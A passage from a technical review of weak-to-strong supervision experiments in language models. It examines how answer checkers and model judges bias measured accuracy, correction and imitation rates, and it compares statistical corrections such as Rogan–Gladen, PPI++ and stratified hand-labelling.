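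They then applied the filter to the supervisor's answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and trained the student by reinforcement learning on the highest-rated answers. They measured accuracy on Omni-MATH with a symbolic matching program, and used a model judge called Omni-Judge for answers the program could not verify. The final test was AIME, a mathematics contest, where they checked the boxed answer by symbolic matching.

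All models in the next table are from the Qwen3 family. The middle columns compare filtered answers with the same number of answers chosen without the filter.

| Supervisor → student | Untrained student | Unfiltered answers | Filtered answers | Correct labels | Recovery with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B → 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 92.5% |
| 1.7B → 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 91.0% |
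| 4B → 8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 91.7% |
| 8B → 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% | 89.2% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so notation probably had little effect on these scores. Notation could matter more in a second experiment, which used MATH for both training and testing. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on unfiltered answers lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on filtered answers raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels. The paper reports a recovery of 92.2%, but its accuracies imply 89.3%.

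The filter may have learned about notation from exact match. It uses activations from just after the supervisor writes its answer, and these could reflect the answer's form as well as its correctness. If exact match rejected correct answers in certain forms, the filter could learn to score those forms lower, and the student would be trained on fewer of them. This would probably exaggerate the benefit of filtering on MATH, as in the invented example with boxes.

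*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* uses a simpler filter that keeps a supervisor's solution only if its final answer matches the reference. The training problems come from the harder levels of MATH, the supervisors are Qwen2.5 models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and the students are Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the 7B student's average accuracy on five tests rose from 30.7% to 45.6% when it trained on all solutions. It rose to 50.8% when the student trained only on solutions marked correct.

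The paper names no checker and takes its evaluation code from another project. Its prompts differed by model size, which could produce the pattern in the example with boxes. The prompt for the smallest models, including this supervisor, asked only for step-by-step reasoning, while the prompt for larger models also asked for a boxed answer. If the checker read boxed answers more reliably than other formats, the supervisor would appear weaker than it was, and its filtered solutions would contain boxed answers more often than its unfiltered ones.

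A filter can also select feedback instead of answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. They kept the criticism for training only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. The first answer could already have been right, so the number of criticisms kept is not the number of corrections.

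The reasoning experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Average accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. In a second experiment with Phi-4 models, accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions, rose from 61.6% to 68.7%.

Recognizing equivalent notation hardly matters in either test. Errors are more likely in the filter. With four options, a strong model can revise its answer to the right letter by luck, so some useless criticism may pass the outcome check. Jin and colleagues added the second check partly to catch such cases. Any useless criticism that still gets through would weaken the training and make the method look less effective than it could be.

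On 60 AIME problems, they also tried criticism without training, and a strong Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%. This is a free-form test, but the gain is two problems.

### Correct answers among the rejected ones

Of these studies, the one by Uzunoğlu and colleagues comes closest to measuring its checker, with a table that breaks down the Omni-MATH answers their filter selected. The symbolic program rejected 147 of the 1.7B supervisor's 416 selected answers, and Omni-Judge accepted 17 of those 147 (12%). Omni-Judge also accepted 35 of the 204 rejected answers from the 4B supervisor (17%) and 24 of the 179 from the 8B supervisor (13%).

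These are rates of disagreement between two checkers. If the judge was always right and the program accepted no wrong answers, they equal $\varphi$ for the selected answers, and the program's $\beta$ was between 6% and 9%. Judges tend to accept some wrong answers, which would make the true rates lower. The selection matters too, because a filter trained on exact match may already have excluded many correct answers in unusual notation.

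A similar rate of wrong rejections would matter for the most surprising result in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, that students improved after training only on solutions whose final answers were marked wrong. The paper does not report how many of these answers were actually correct. The next table estimates the share that were correct from each supervisor's accuracy on MATH, assuming $\alpha$ = 2% and $\beta$ = 5% or 10%. The last three columns give the student's average accuracy on the five tests.

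| Supervisor → student | Supervisor's MATH accuracy | Correct answers among "wrong" ones, $\beta$ = 5% to 10% | Untrained | Marked wrong only | All solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B | 59.0% | 7% to 13% | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% |
| 7B → 14B | 77.8% | 15% to 26% | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| 14B → 32B | 80.6% | 17% to 30% | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% |

The estimates are rough because they use the supervisors' test accuracy, which may have differed from their accuracy on the training problems. Still, misclassified correct answers probably can't explain most of the gain in the first row. They would make up at most about an eighth of the training data, yet the student gained 13.1 points, compared with 14.9 from training on all solutions.

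The other two rows are weaker evidence that wrong solutions can teach correct reasoning, because a quarter or more of their "wrong" solutions may have been right. The 14B student did slightly better with wrong solutions than with all solutions, but that difference means little in any case. The paper reports the all-solutions condition twice, and the two sets of results differ by up to 2.5 points on individual tests, although their averages are 49.9% and 50.0%.

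Researchers could settle the question by re-examining the rejected solutions, removing the correct ones and training again. When Zhu and Kang did this with another set of supposedly wrong labels, much of the apparent benefit disappeared.

### The starting point of a gain

Even if the solutions marked wrong really were wrong, the students may have learned something other than reasoning from them. The untrained 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give 25%, which suggests that the checker could not parse many of its answers. After training on solutions marked wrong, the student scored 35.9%.

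The student's score rose from 13.6% to 37.9% on Minerva, a set of university-level questions. Minerva and GPQA together account for 70% of its average gain. It gained 10 points on MATH and got one more problem right on a 40-problem contest. Learning to finish with an answer the checker can read could therefore explain a good part of the improvement. The paper does not separate this effect from the rest of the gain.

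A low starting point matters for recovery figures as well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's. With $a_0$ for the accuracy of the untrained student,

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{a-a_0}{g-a_0}.$$

The 1.7B supervisor solves 4.3% of the AIME problems. Measured from that baseline, the 4B student's PGR is 95% with the filter and 82% without it, compared with recoveries of 92.5% and 72.5% when measured from the untrained student's accuracy of 10.9%. If the checker had also missed some of the untrained student's correct answers, and that student's true accuracy were 14%, recovery would fall to 90% with the filter and 63% without it.

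The difference is greatest in chess. Untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so recovery is measured from zero and includes learning the format. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student trained on filtered moves from a 1-billion-parameter supervisor had a recovery of 78%. The supervisor, which had received brief training in writing moves, was right on 28.5% of the puzzles. Measured from the supervisor's accuracy, PGR is only 52%.

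### Filtering by the supervisor's consistency

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filtered training answers without using reference answers. They had the supervisor answer each training question ten times and kept the most common answer if its share reached a chosen threshold. After training the student on these answers, they had it answer the discarded questions and filtered its answers the same way. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets of filtered answers.

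The supervisors were chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the students were base models with 67 or 70 billion. The reported results are accuracy and performance gap recovered (PGR) on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems.

| Models and test | Supervisor | Correct labels | Unfiltered: accuracy | Unfiltered: PGR | Both stages: accuracy | Both stages: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 75.2% | 7% | 81.5% | 121% |
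| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 27.2% | 36% | 35.2% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 62.4% | 51% | 72.9% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 66% | 21.8% | 127% |

The main text gives 18.2% for the unfiltered Llama student on MATH, but the appendix gives 27.2%, and only the appendix figure matches the reported PGR.

Filtering by consistency still requires a rule for when two answers are the same, and Shi and colleagues do not describe theirs. If it treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, a supervisor that gave each five times would have a consistency of 50% instead of 100%. The filter would then favour questions whose answers can be written in only one way.

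They found that strict thresholds removed hard questions and reduced the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. They attribute this to the supervisor's uncertainty, which is probably the main reason. But probability answers are often fractions that can also be written as decimals or percentages, so a matching rule that rejected equivalent forms might also have contributed.

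They also discarded responses that had no valid answer or were in the wrong format. This makes the student's training data more readable than the supervisor's ordinary output, so the student's measured gain may come partly from better formatting.

PGR is very sensitive to such errors on GSM8K because the gap between the Llama 3 supervisor and the ceiling is only 5.6 points. If the checker had missed 16 of the supervisor's correct answers among the 1,319 test questions, the supervisor's true accuracy would be 76.0%. The unfiltered student's PGR would then be −18% instead of 7%, and the filtered student's would be 126% instead of 121%. The checker may plausibly have missed some answers, because this supervisor did worse than expected until its prompt included a worked example, which also showed the answer format.

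Test size and the choice of threshold affect these figures too. The table gives the best result among several thresholds. For the DeepSeek student on MATH, the same thresholds gave a PGR of 107% on 5,000 problems, compared with 127% on 500.

### A direct count of copied wrong answers

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies distillation, in which a strong model teaches a weaker one, and counts copied mistakes in free-form answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher continues unfinished solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Unlike in a weak-to-strong experiment, the stronger model is the teacher, and it reads the weaker model's text without having been trained on it.

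The main count uses 85 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, on problems that the stronger model could solve by itself at least half the time. The researchers cut each solution at seven points and had the stronger model write 16 continuations from each point, plus 16 solutions from scratch. They repeated the experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 106 wrong solutions.

| Weaker model | Where the stronger model starts | Correct | Same wrong answer | Other outcome |
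|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | From scratch | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| 1.7B | Near the end of the wrong solution | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 0.6B | From scratch | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.6B | Near the end of the wrong solution | 38% | 15% | 47% |

The middle columns correspond to the correction rate $c$ and the imitation rate $m$. The solutions from scratch also show how often the stronger model reaches the same wrong answer by coincidence, because it writes them without seeing the wrong solution. The rise from 1% to 35% is therefore good evidence that the wrong solution misled the stronger model. When the unfinished solution came from a correct response, the stronger model still answered correctly at least 93% of the time.

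The paper grades mathematical answers with Math-Verify, but its description of this experiment doesn't say how the researchers decided that two wrong answers were the same. They could have compared them with Math-Verify or as strings. The choice probably made little difference, because the problems come from DAPO-Math-17k, where the answers are whole numbers. If the comparison was too strict, it missed some copied answers and the 35% is too low.

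Wrongly rejecting the weaker model's answers would have the opposite effect, because a correct continuation could then count as a copied mistake. The 1% baseline suggests that this was rare, because if many of the 85 answers had been correct, the stronger model would probably have reached them often from scratch. The researchers also excluded solutions that hit the length limit without an answer, so that unfinished responses wouldn't count as mistakes.

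### The studies compared

The last column of the table is inference throughout, since none of these experiments tested how its checker affected the result.

| Study | Task and models | Checker | Measure and main result | Likely direction of bias (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Two-option language tasks and chess; GPT-4 family | Label comparison; first move | Accuracy, PGR and agreement; larger students copied fewer mistakes | Wrong labels hide part of the fall in copying |
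| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Mathematics and chess; mainly Qwen3 | Exact match to train the filter; symbolic matching to score; model judge on Omni-MATH | Recovery of 89% to 92.5% on AIME | Small on AIME; may favour filtering on MATH |
| *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* | Mathematics and GPQA; Qwen2.5 | Not named | Accuracy; 30.7% to 43.8% after training on solutions marked wrong | Overstates what wrong solutions teach |
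| Shi and colleagues | GSM8K and MATH; Llama 3 and DeepSeek | Not described | PGR; 7% to 121% for Llama 3 on GSM8K | Overstates the benefit of filtering if it improves formatting |
| Jin and colleagues | GPQA and IFEval; Qwen3 and Phi-4 | Outcome check and usefulness check to filter | Accuracy; 38.2% to 42.7% on GPQA | Little in scoring; lucky revisions weaken training |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* | Mathematics; Qwen3 | Math-Verify; rule for matching wrong answers not stated | Copied wrong answers; 1% to 35% | Too low if matching was strict |

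## Correcting the rates with a hand-labelled sample

Researchers can undo much of a checker's effect on a measured rate by hand-labelling a sample of answers, estimating how often the checker was wrong on them, and adjusting the rate. Statisticians worked out this adjustment for a single accuracy decades ago. A correction rate is harder to adjust because it depends on two verdicts per question, one for each model's answer. If the checker's errors on the two models are linked, the usual adjustment can make the rate less accurate.

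### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

A model with true accuracy $p$ has a measured accuracy of $p' = \alpha + Jp$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\hat p = \frac{p' - \hat\alpha}{\hat J},$$

where the hats mark estimates. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ estimated from a calibration sample (answers that people have labelled and the judge has also marked). The judge in their main simulation has $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 0.10$, so $J = 0.60$. If it accepts 660 of 1,000 answers, the estimated accuracy is $(0.66-0.30)/0.60 = 0.60$.

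The estimate is less certain than the raw figure, because the error rates are themselves estimates. For $n$ unlabelled answers and a calibration sample with $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p'(1-p')}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, and three-quarters of the variance comes from the calibration sample. An interval based only on the raw verdicts would run from 0.63 to 0.69 and exclude the true value. Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. Their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level, while the raw interval almost always missed it at all but a few levels.

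They also ask whether the labels would be better used to score the model directly. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal and unlabelled answers are unlimited, their formula implies that the correction gives a lower variance than direct scoring only if $J$ is above about 0.71, and then only for accuracies near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The checker in the running example, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.10$, has a $J$ of 0.88, which is well above the threshold.

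### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference skips the error rates. It starts from the measured accuracy on unlabelled answers and subtracts the average amount by which the checker overstated accuracy on the labelled ones:

$$\hat p = p' - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(v_j - y_j).$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if the checker accepted labelled answer $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that answer was correct. Suppose the judge from the previous example accepts 132 of 200 randomly chosen answers, and people find that 120 of the 200 are correct. The judge has overstated accuracy by six points, so the estimate is again $0.66 - 0.06 = 0.60$.

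A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the checker:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(p' - \bar v),$$

where $\bar y$ is the accuracy on the labelled answers according to people and $\bar v$ is their accuracy according to the checker. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the previous formula, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the checker. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, so a poor checker gets little weight.

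*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. It proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect checker with a positive $J$, in large samples where the labelled answers are a random subset. It also shows that, for right-or-wrong outcomes, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest possible variance. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a model with 60% accuracy, 1,000 unlabelled answers and 200 labelled ones.

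| Method | 95% margin, $\alpha=0.30$, $\beta=0.10$ | 95% margin, $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 points | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points | ±4.2 points |
| The 200 labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |

With the lenient judge, Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the hand labels alone. PPI++ can't do worse than the hand labels alone, at least in large samples, because it can set $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the judge's verdicts.

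The differences grow as the checker gets worse. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when the judge was right only 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, using a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as labels. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27–0.30 for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for prediction-powered inference and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, on a scale where a width of 1 covers every possible win rate.

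Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It still works when accuracy differs between the labelled and unlabelled answers. Suppose their judge marks answers from a model that is 50% accurate, but the labels come from an older set in which 75% of answers were correct. The judge overstates accuracy by ten points on the new answers but not at all on the old ones. Prediction-powered inference therefore subtracts nothing and gives 60%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 50% if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have stayed the same.

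The two papers address different questions. If researchers label a random sample of the experiment's own answers, accuracy can differ between the labelled and unlabelled answers only by chance, and PPI++ is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is better when they reuse old labels, provided the checker's error rates carry over to the new models.

### Inverting the four-cell table

The Rogan–Gladen idea extends to the table of supervisor and student verdicts. If the checker's errors on the two models are independent, the expected measured table is $N' = Q_W^{\top} N Q_S$, where each $Q$ holds the error rates for one model. Multiplying by the inverse matrices recovers the true table:

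$$N = (Q_W^{\top})^{-1} N' \,Q_S^{-1}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \frac{1}{J}\begin{pmatrix} 1-\alpha & -\beta \\ -\alpha & 1-\beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

The next table does this for the 60% supervisor in the 1,000-question example, one model at a time.

| | Measured | Student's errors undone | Both models' errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 440.8 | 488.4 | 540 |
| Only supervisor right | 107.2 | 59.6 | 60 |
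| Only student right | 160.0 | 171.6 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 292.0 | 280.4 | 280 |
| **Correction rate** | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Correcting only the checker's errors on the student's answers makes the correction rate less accurate, because it restores hidden corrections while some correct supervisor answers are still marked wrong. The next step takes the 171.6 questions on which only the student seems right and subtracts those that the supervisor probably also got right, leaving $(0.90 \times 171.6 - 0.10 \times 488.4)/0.88 = 120$.

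Each step divides by $J$, so the calculation multiplies sampling noise in the counts by roughly $1/J^2$. The next table gives the standard error of the corrected rate for 1,000 questions, assuming researchers know the error rates exactly.

| Checker | $1/J^2$ | Standard error, 60% supervisor | Standard error, 90% supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| $\alpha = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.10$ | 1.3 | 0.030 | 0.092 |
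| $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.25$ | 4 | 0.087 | 0.31 |

With the worst checker and the 90% supervisor, a true rate of 0.30 could easily come out as 0 or 0.60.

Uncertainty about the error rates adds to this. If the true $\beta$ is 10%, labelling 100 correct answers gives an estimate with a standard error of three percentage points. With an estimate one standard error too low, at 7%, the inversion returns 0.32 for the 60% supervisor and 0.42 for the 90% supervisor. With an estimate one standard error too high, at 13%, it returns 0.28 and 0.02. A calibration sample large enough to measure accuracy can therefore be far too small to measure correction.

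### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labels are expensive, so researchers might estimate the error rates on one model's answers and use them for both models. Fiedler tested this shortcut for differences in accuracy. When both models share a calibration, $\alpha$ cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by $J$. This correction can enlarge a raw difference but cannot fix a wrong sign.

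Fiedler simulated two models whose accuracies differed by five points, and a judge whose $J$ was 0.30 on one of them. The bias from sharing a calibration grew steadily as the judge's $J$ on the other model rose. By the time the two values of $J$ differed by 0.30, the correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts.

The test on real answers used MMLU-Pro questions, a third of them for calibration. The shared calibration came from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, and Fiedler applied it to Gemma 3 12B as well. In the earlier comparison of raw verdicts, both judges had a much lower $J$ on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's. The difference came mostly from false negatives. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The next table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

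| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.8 |

In the biology result, the raw verdicts already had the wrong sign before calibration, although Fiedler describes the result as a sign reversal under shared calibration. Sharing the calibration made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Separate calibrations removed most of the bias, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead.

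Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before trusting a shared calibration. This reveals the problem in biology, where the interval for the difference clearly excluded zero, but not in mathematics. The difference in $J$ for mathematics was only 0.03 and its interval included zero, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind.

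These judges saw a model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and no reference answer, so the error rates of a checker that compares answers with a reference should differ less between models. But a correction rate can be sensitive to small differences. In an earlier example, a checker with no false positives rejected 4% of the correct answers from a supervisor with 90% accuracy and 8% of the correct answers from its student, and the measured correction rate was 0.42. Inverting the table with the two separate rates gives 0.30. Using 4% for both models gives 0.29, which is nearly right. Using 8% for both gives −0.09, because the estimated number of false corrections is then larger than the total number of apparent corrections. If researchers can measure $\beta$ on only one model's answers, they should choose the supervisor's.

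### When the errors are shared

Using separate error rates for each model does not help if the checker makes the same mistakes on both. In the earlier 60% example with fully shared errors, the inversion moved the correction rate from 0.24 to 0.13, further from the true 0.30, even though it used the exact $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each model.

The inversion correctly restores the denominator, the number of supervisor mistakes, to 400, because that number depends only on verdicts about the supervisor. The numerator is wrong because the calculation removes false corrections that never occurred. It uses the 492 questions on which the checker accepted both answers to estimate how many other correct supervisor answers the checker rejected while accepting the student's. On that basis it subtracts about 62 questions from the corrections. But the checker rejected both answers in those cases, so they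 were never among the apparent corrections. The estimate falls to 53 corrections, although the student made 120.

The next table shows the verdicts on questions that both models answered correctly.

| Checker's verdicts | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 81% | 90% |
| Accepts only the supervisor's answer | 9% | 0% |
| Accepts only the student's answer | 9% | 0% |
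| Rejects both | 1% | 10% |

In each column, $\beta$ is 10% for both the supervisor and the student, so researchers need labels for the supervisor's and student's answers to the same questions to know which column applies. Labelling ten thousand answers from each would not be enough if the two sets of answers were to different questions.

With such pairs, they could estimate how often each true combination produces each observed one and invert that larger matrix instead. It is four by four and has 12 separate error probabilities, compared with four for two independently judged models. Lee and colleagues give the formula for any number of categories, but warn that each category needs enough labelled examples and that rare ones may have to be merged. A supervisor with 90% accuracy makes few mistakes, so some rows would be estimated from only a handful of pairs.

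### Repeat interviews

Labour economists used this inversion, and recognised its weakness, long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows*, Abowd and Zellner (1985) adjusted monthly changes in job status in the US Current Population Survey, which Poterba and Summers also studied. Abowd and Zellner's human labels came from the survey's repeat interviews, and they treated the Census Bureau's final answer as true.

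From these interviews they built an error matrix for three statuses. Interviewers had correctly recorded about 99% of employed people and 99% of those outside the labour force, but only 88.6% of unemployed people, with 9.5% of the unemployed recorded as outside the labour force. Abowd and Zellner then inverted the monthly table with one error matrix for each month, as in the supervisor–student calculation.

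For 1977 to 1982, the adjustment reduced estimated movements between statuses by 8% to 49%. For instance, the estimated share of the population that moved from outside the labour force into a job in an average month fell from 1.88% to 1.03%. Among people unemployed in one month, the estimated share still unemployed in the next rose from 53.8% to 63.7%.

Abowd and Zellner point out that perfectly correlated errors would create no false movements, so the adjustment would remove real ones, as it does in the shared-error example. They could not test the assumption that errors are independent, because the repeat interviews did not cover the same household in consecutive months. They recommended that the Census Bureau reinterview some households in two consecutive months, which is the survey equivalent of labelling supervisor–student pairs.

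They also note that a repeat interview misses any error the household makes both times, such as misunderstanding the question. Similarly, a person who labels answers by comparing them with the reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. To find wrong references, labellers have to check the solution itself.

### A labelling plan

Researchers who have stored both models' responses can avoid inverting anything. They sort the questions into the four observed cells, label a random sample of pairs from each, and scale the results up to the size of the cell. Let $M_h$ be the number of questions in cell $h$ and $m_h$ the number of pairs labelled there. Among the labelled pairs, let $w_h$ be the number in which the supervisor was really wrong and $x_h$ the number of those that the student really corrected. Then

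$$\hat c = \frac{\sum_h M_h\, x_h/m_h}{\sum_h M_h\, w_h/m_h}.$$

Replacing $x_h$ with the number of copied mistakes gives the imitation rate. This method is the pair version of an estimator that Chen and colleagues recommend for single accuracies. Their estimator averages the human labels separately for accepted and rejected answers, then weights each average by how often that verdict occurs. The pair version makes no assumption about how the checker's errors are related.

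The next table shows what labellers would find, on average, in the shared-error example.

| Observed cell | Questions | Pairs to label | Supervisor really wrong | Real corrections | Copied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 492 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Only supervisor accepted | 56 | 20 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Only student accepted | 108 | 30 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Both rejected | 344 | 100 | 82.6% | 3.4% | 45.6% |

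Weighting the percentages by cell size gives 400 supervisor mistakes, 120 corrections and 160 copied mistakes, so the estimates centre on the true rates of 0.30 and 0.40. Half the labels go to the last cell because it mixes real shared mistakes with the 54 questions that both models got right. If the errors were independent, the cell where the checker accepted only the student would need more labels, since about a third of the apparent corrections there would be false. A pilot of about 20 pairs per cell would help researchers decide how to divide the remaining labels.

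The 200 labelled pairs give a 95% margin of about ±0.06 on the correction rate, including uncertainty from both the labelling and the limited number of questions. Labelling 200 pairs at random and ignoring the checker would give ±0.10, and labelling all 1,000 would give ±0.045. For the 90% supervisor, the three margins are about ±0.11, ±0.20 and ±0.09. That supervisor makes only 100 mistakes, so the interval is wide even if every pair is labelled, and narrowing it further takes more questions.

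Skipping the cells where the checker accepted the supervisor's answer saves about a third of the labels, but it can give the wrong answer if the accepted mistakes are not a random subset of all mistakes. They may not be, as with the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an automated check on an ordering assistant flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects, so there was no signal for the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct.

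The cell where the checker accepted both answers is also the largest, so even rare errors there matter. If labellers find no supervisor mistakes in 50 pairs, the true share could still be nearly 6%, or about 29 questions. With the 90% supervisor, the number could be more than 40, which is large compared with 100 real mistakes. A labeller who wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers would also add about ten false supervisor mistakes in this cell, so a second person should label the same pairs independently.

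Labellers should see the two responses in random order, without the models' names or the checker's verdicts. A labeller who knows which response came from the stronger model may give it the benefit of the doubt, which would look like correction. As in Chang and colleagues' procedure, labellers should write down each response's final answer before they see the reference. If they judge both answers wrong, they should then decide whether the two are the same, using a rule set in advance for cases such as rounding.

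A model could do the matching if there are too many pairs to match by hand, but the labels would have to be good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. They labelled 164 pairs of criticisms by hand, had GPT-5.4 judge 65,704 pairs, and corrected the result with Rogan–Gladen. The judge recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones, which implies that it wrongly matched 3 of 94 non-matching pairs. After correction, two human reviewers made the same criticism in only 3.1% of pairs. If the judge had wrongly matched two or four of the 94, the estimate would have been 4.3% or 1.9%. Copied wrong answers are usually more common than this, but a method that nearly eliminates imitation would make them rare enough to cause the same problem.

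To get the interval, researchers can resample the data many times and recalculate the rate each time. Each draw should take whole questions, keeping both models' answers together. Fiedler did this for accuracy differences, and Kim and colleagues resampled whole papers because criticisms of one paper are related. Multiple answers to a question from one training run should also stay together. A cell with no labelled errors will have none in any resample, so the interval will be too narrow. A rough fix is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary non-error to each cell, much as Lee and colleagues do for their error rates.

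### Labels or a better checker

Labelling 200 pairs means reading 400 responses. The 45 scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, 908 of them twice, which is about seven minutes per rating. At that speed, labelling each response once would take about 48 hours. Judging a mathematical answer against a worked solution is easier, and at two minutes per response the labelling would take about 13 hours.

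Improving the checker also takes time, but researchers only have to do it once and can use the improved checker in later experiments. The next table compares the rules from the earlier Skywork-OR1 example, used alone, with the same rules followed by Ma and colleagues' trained judge. Neither version uses labels from the experiment, and the true correction rate is 0.30.

| Checker | 60% supervisor: independent errors | 60% supervisor: fully shared errors | 90% supervisor: independent errors | 90% supervisor: fully shared errors |
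|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Rules, then trained judge | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

With the 60% supervisor, the rate measured by the better checker is off by at most 0.04, no matter how the errors are related. That is smaller than the margin of error from 200 labelled pairs, so the labels would add little in an experiment of this size. With the 90% supervisor, the rate can be off by 0.12, and the labels are worth collecting. They also become more valuable as the test set grows, because more questions reduce sampling error but not the checker's bias.

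It makes sense to improve the checker and re-score the stored answers before drawing the labelled sample from the new cells. Many of the errors Xin found, such as rejecting a fraction because of a full stop, take minutes to fix, so they don't justify hours of labelling. When researchers compare several students of one supervisor on the same questions, they need to label each sampled supervisor answer only once.
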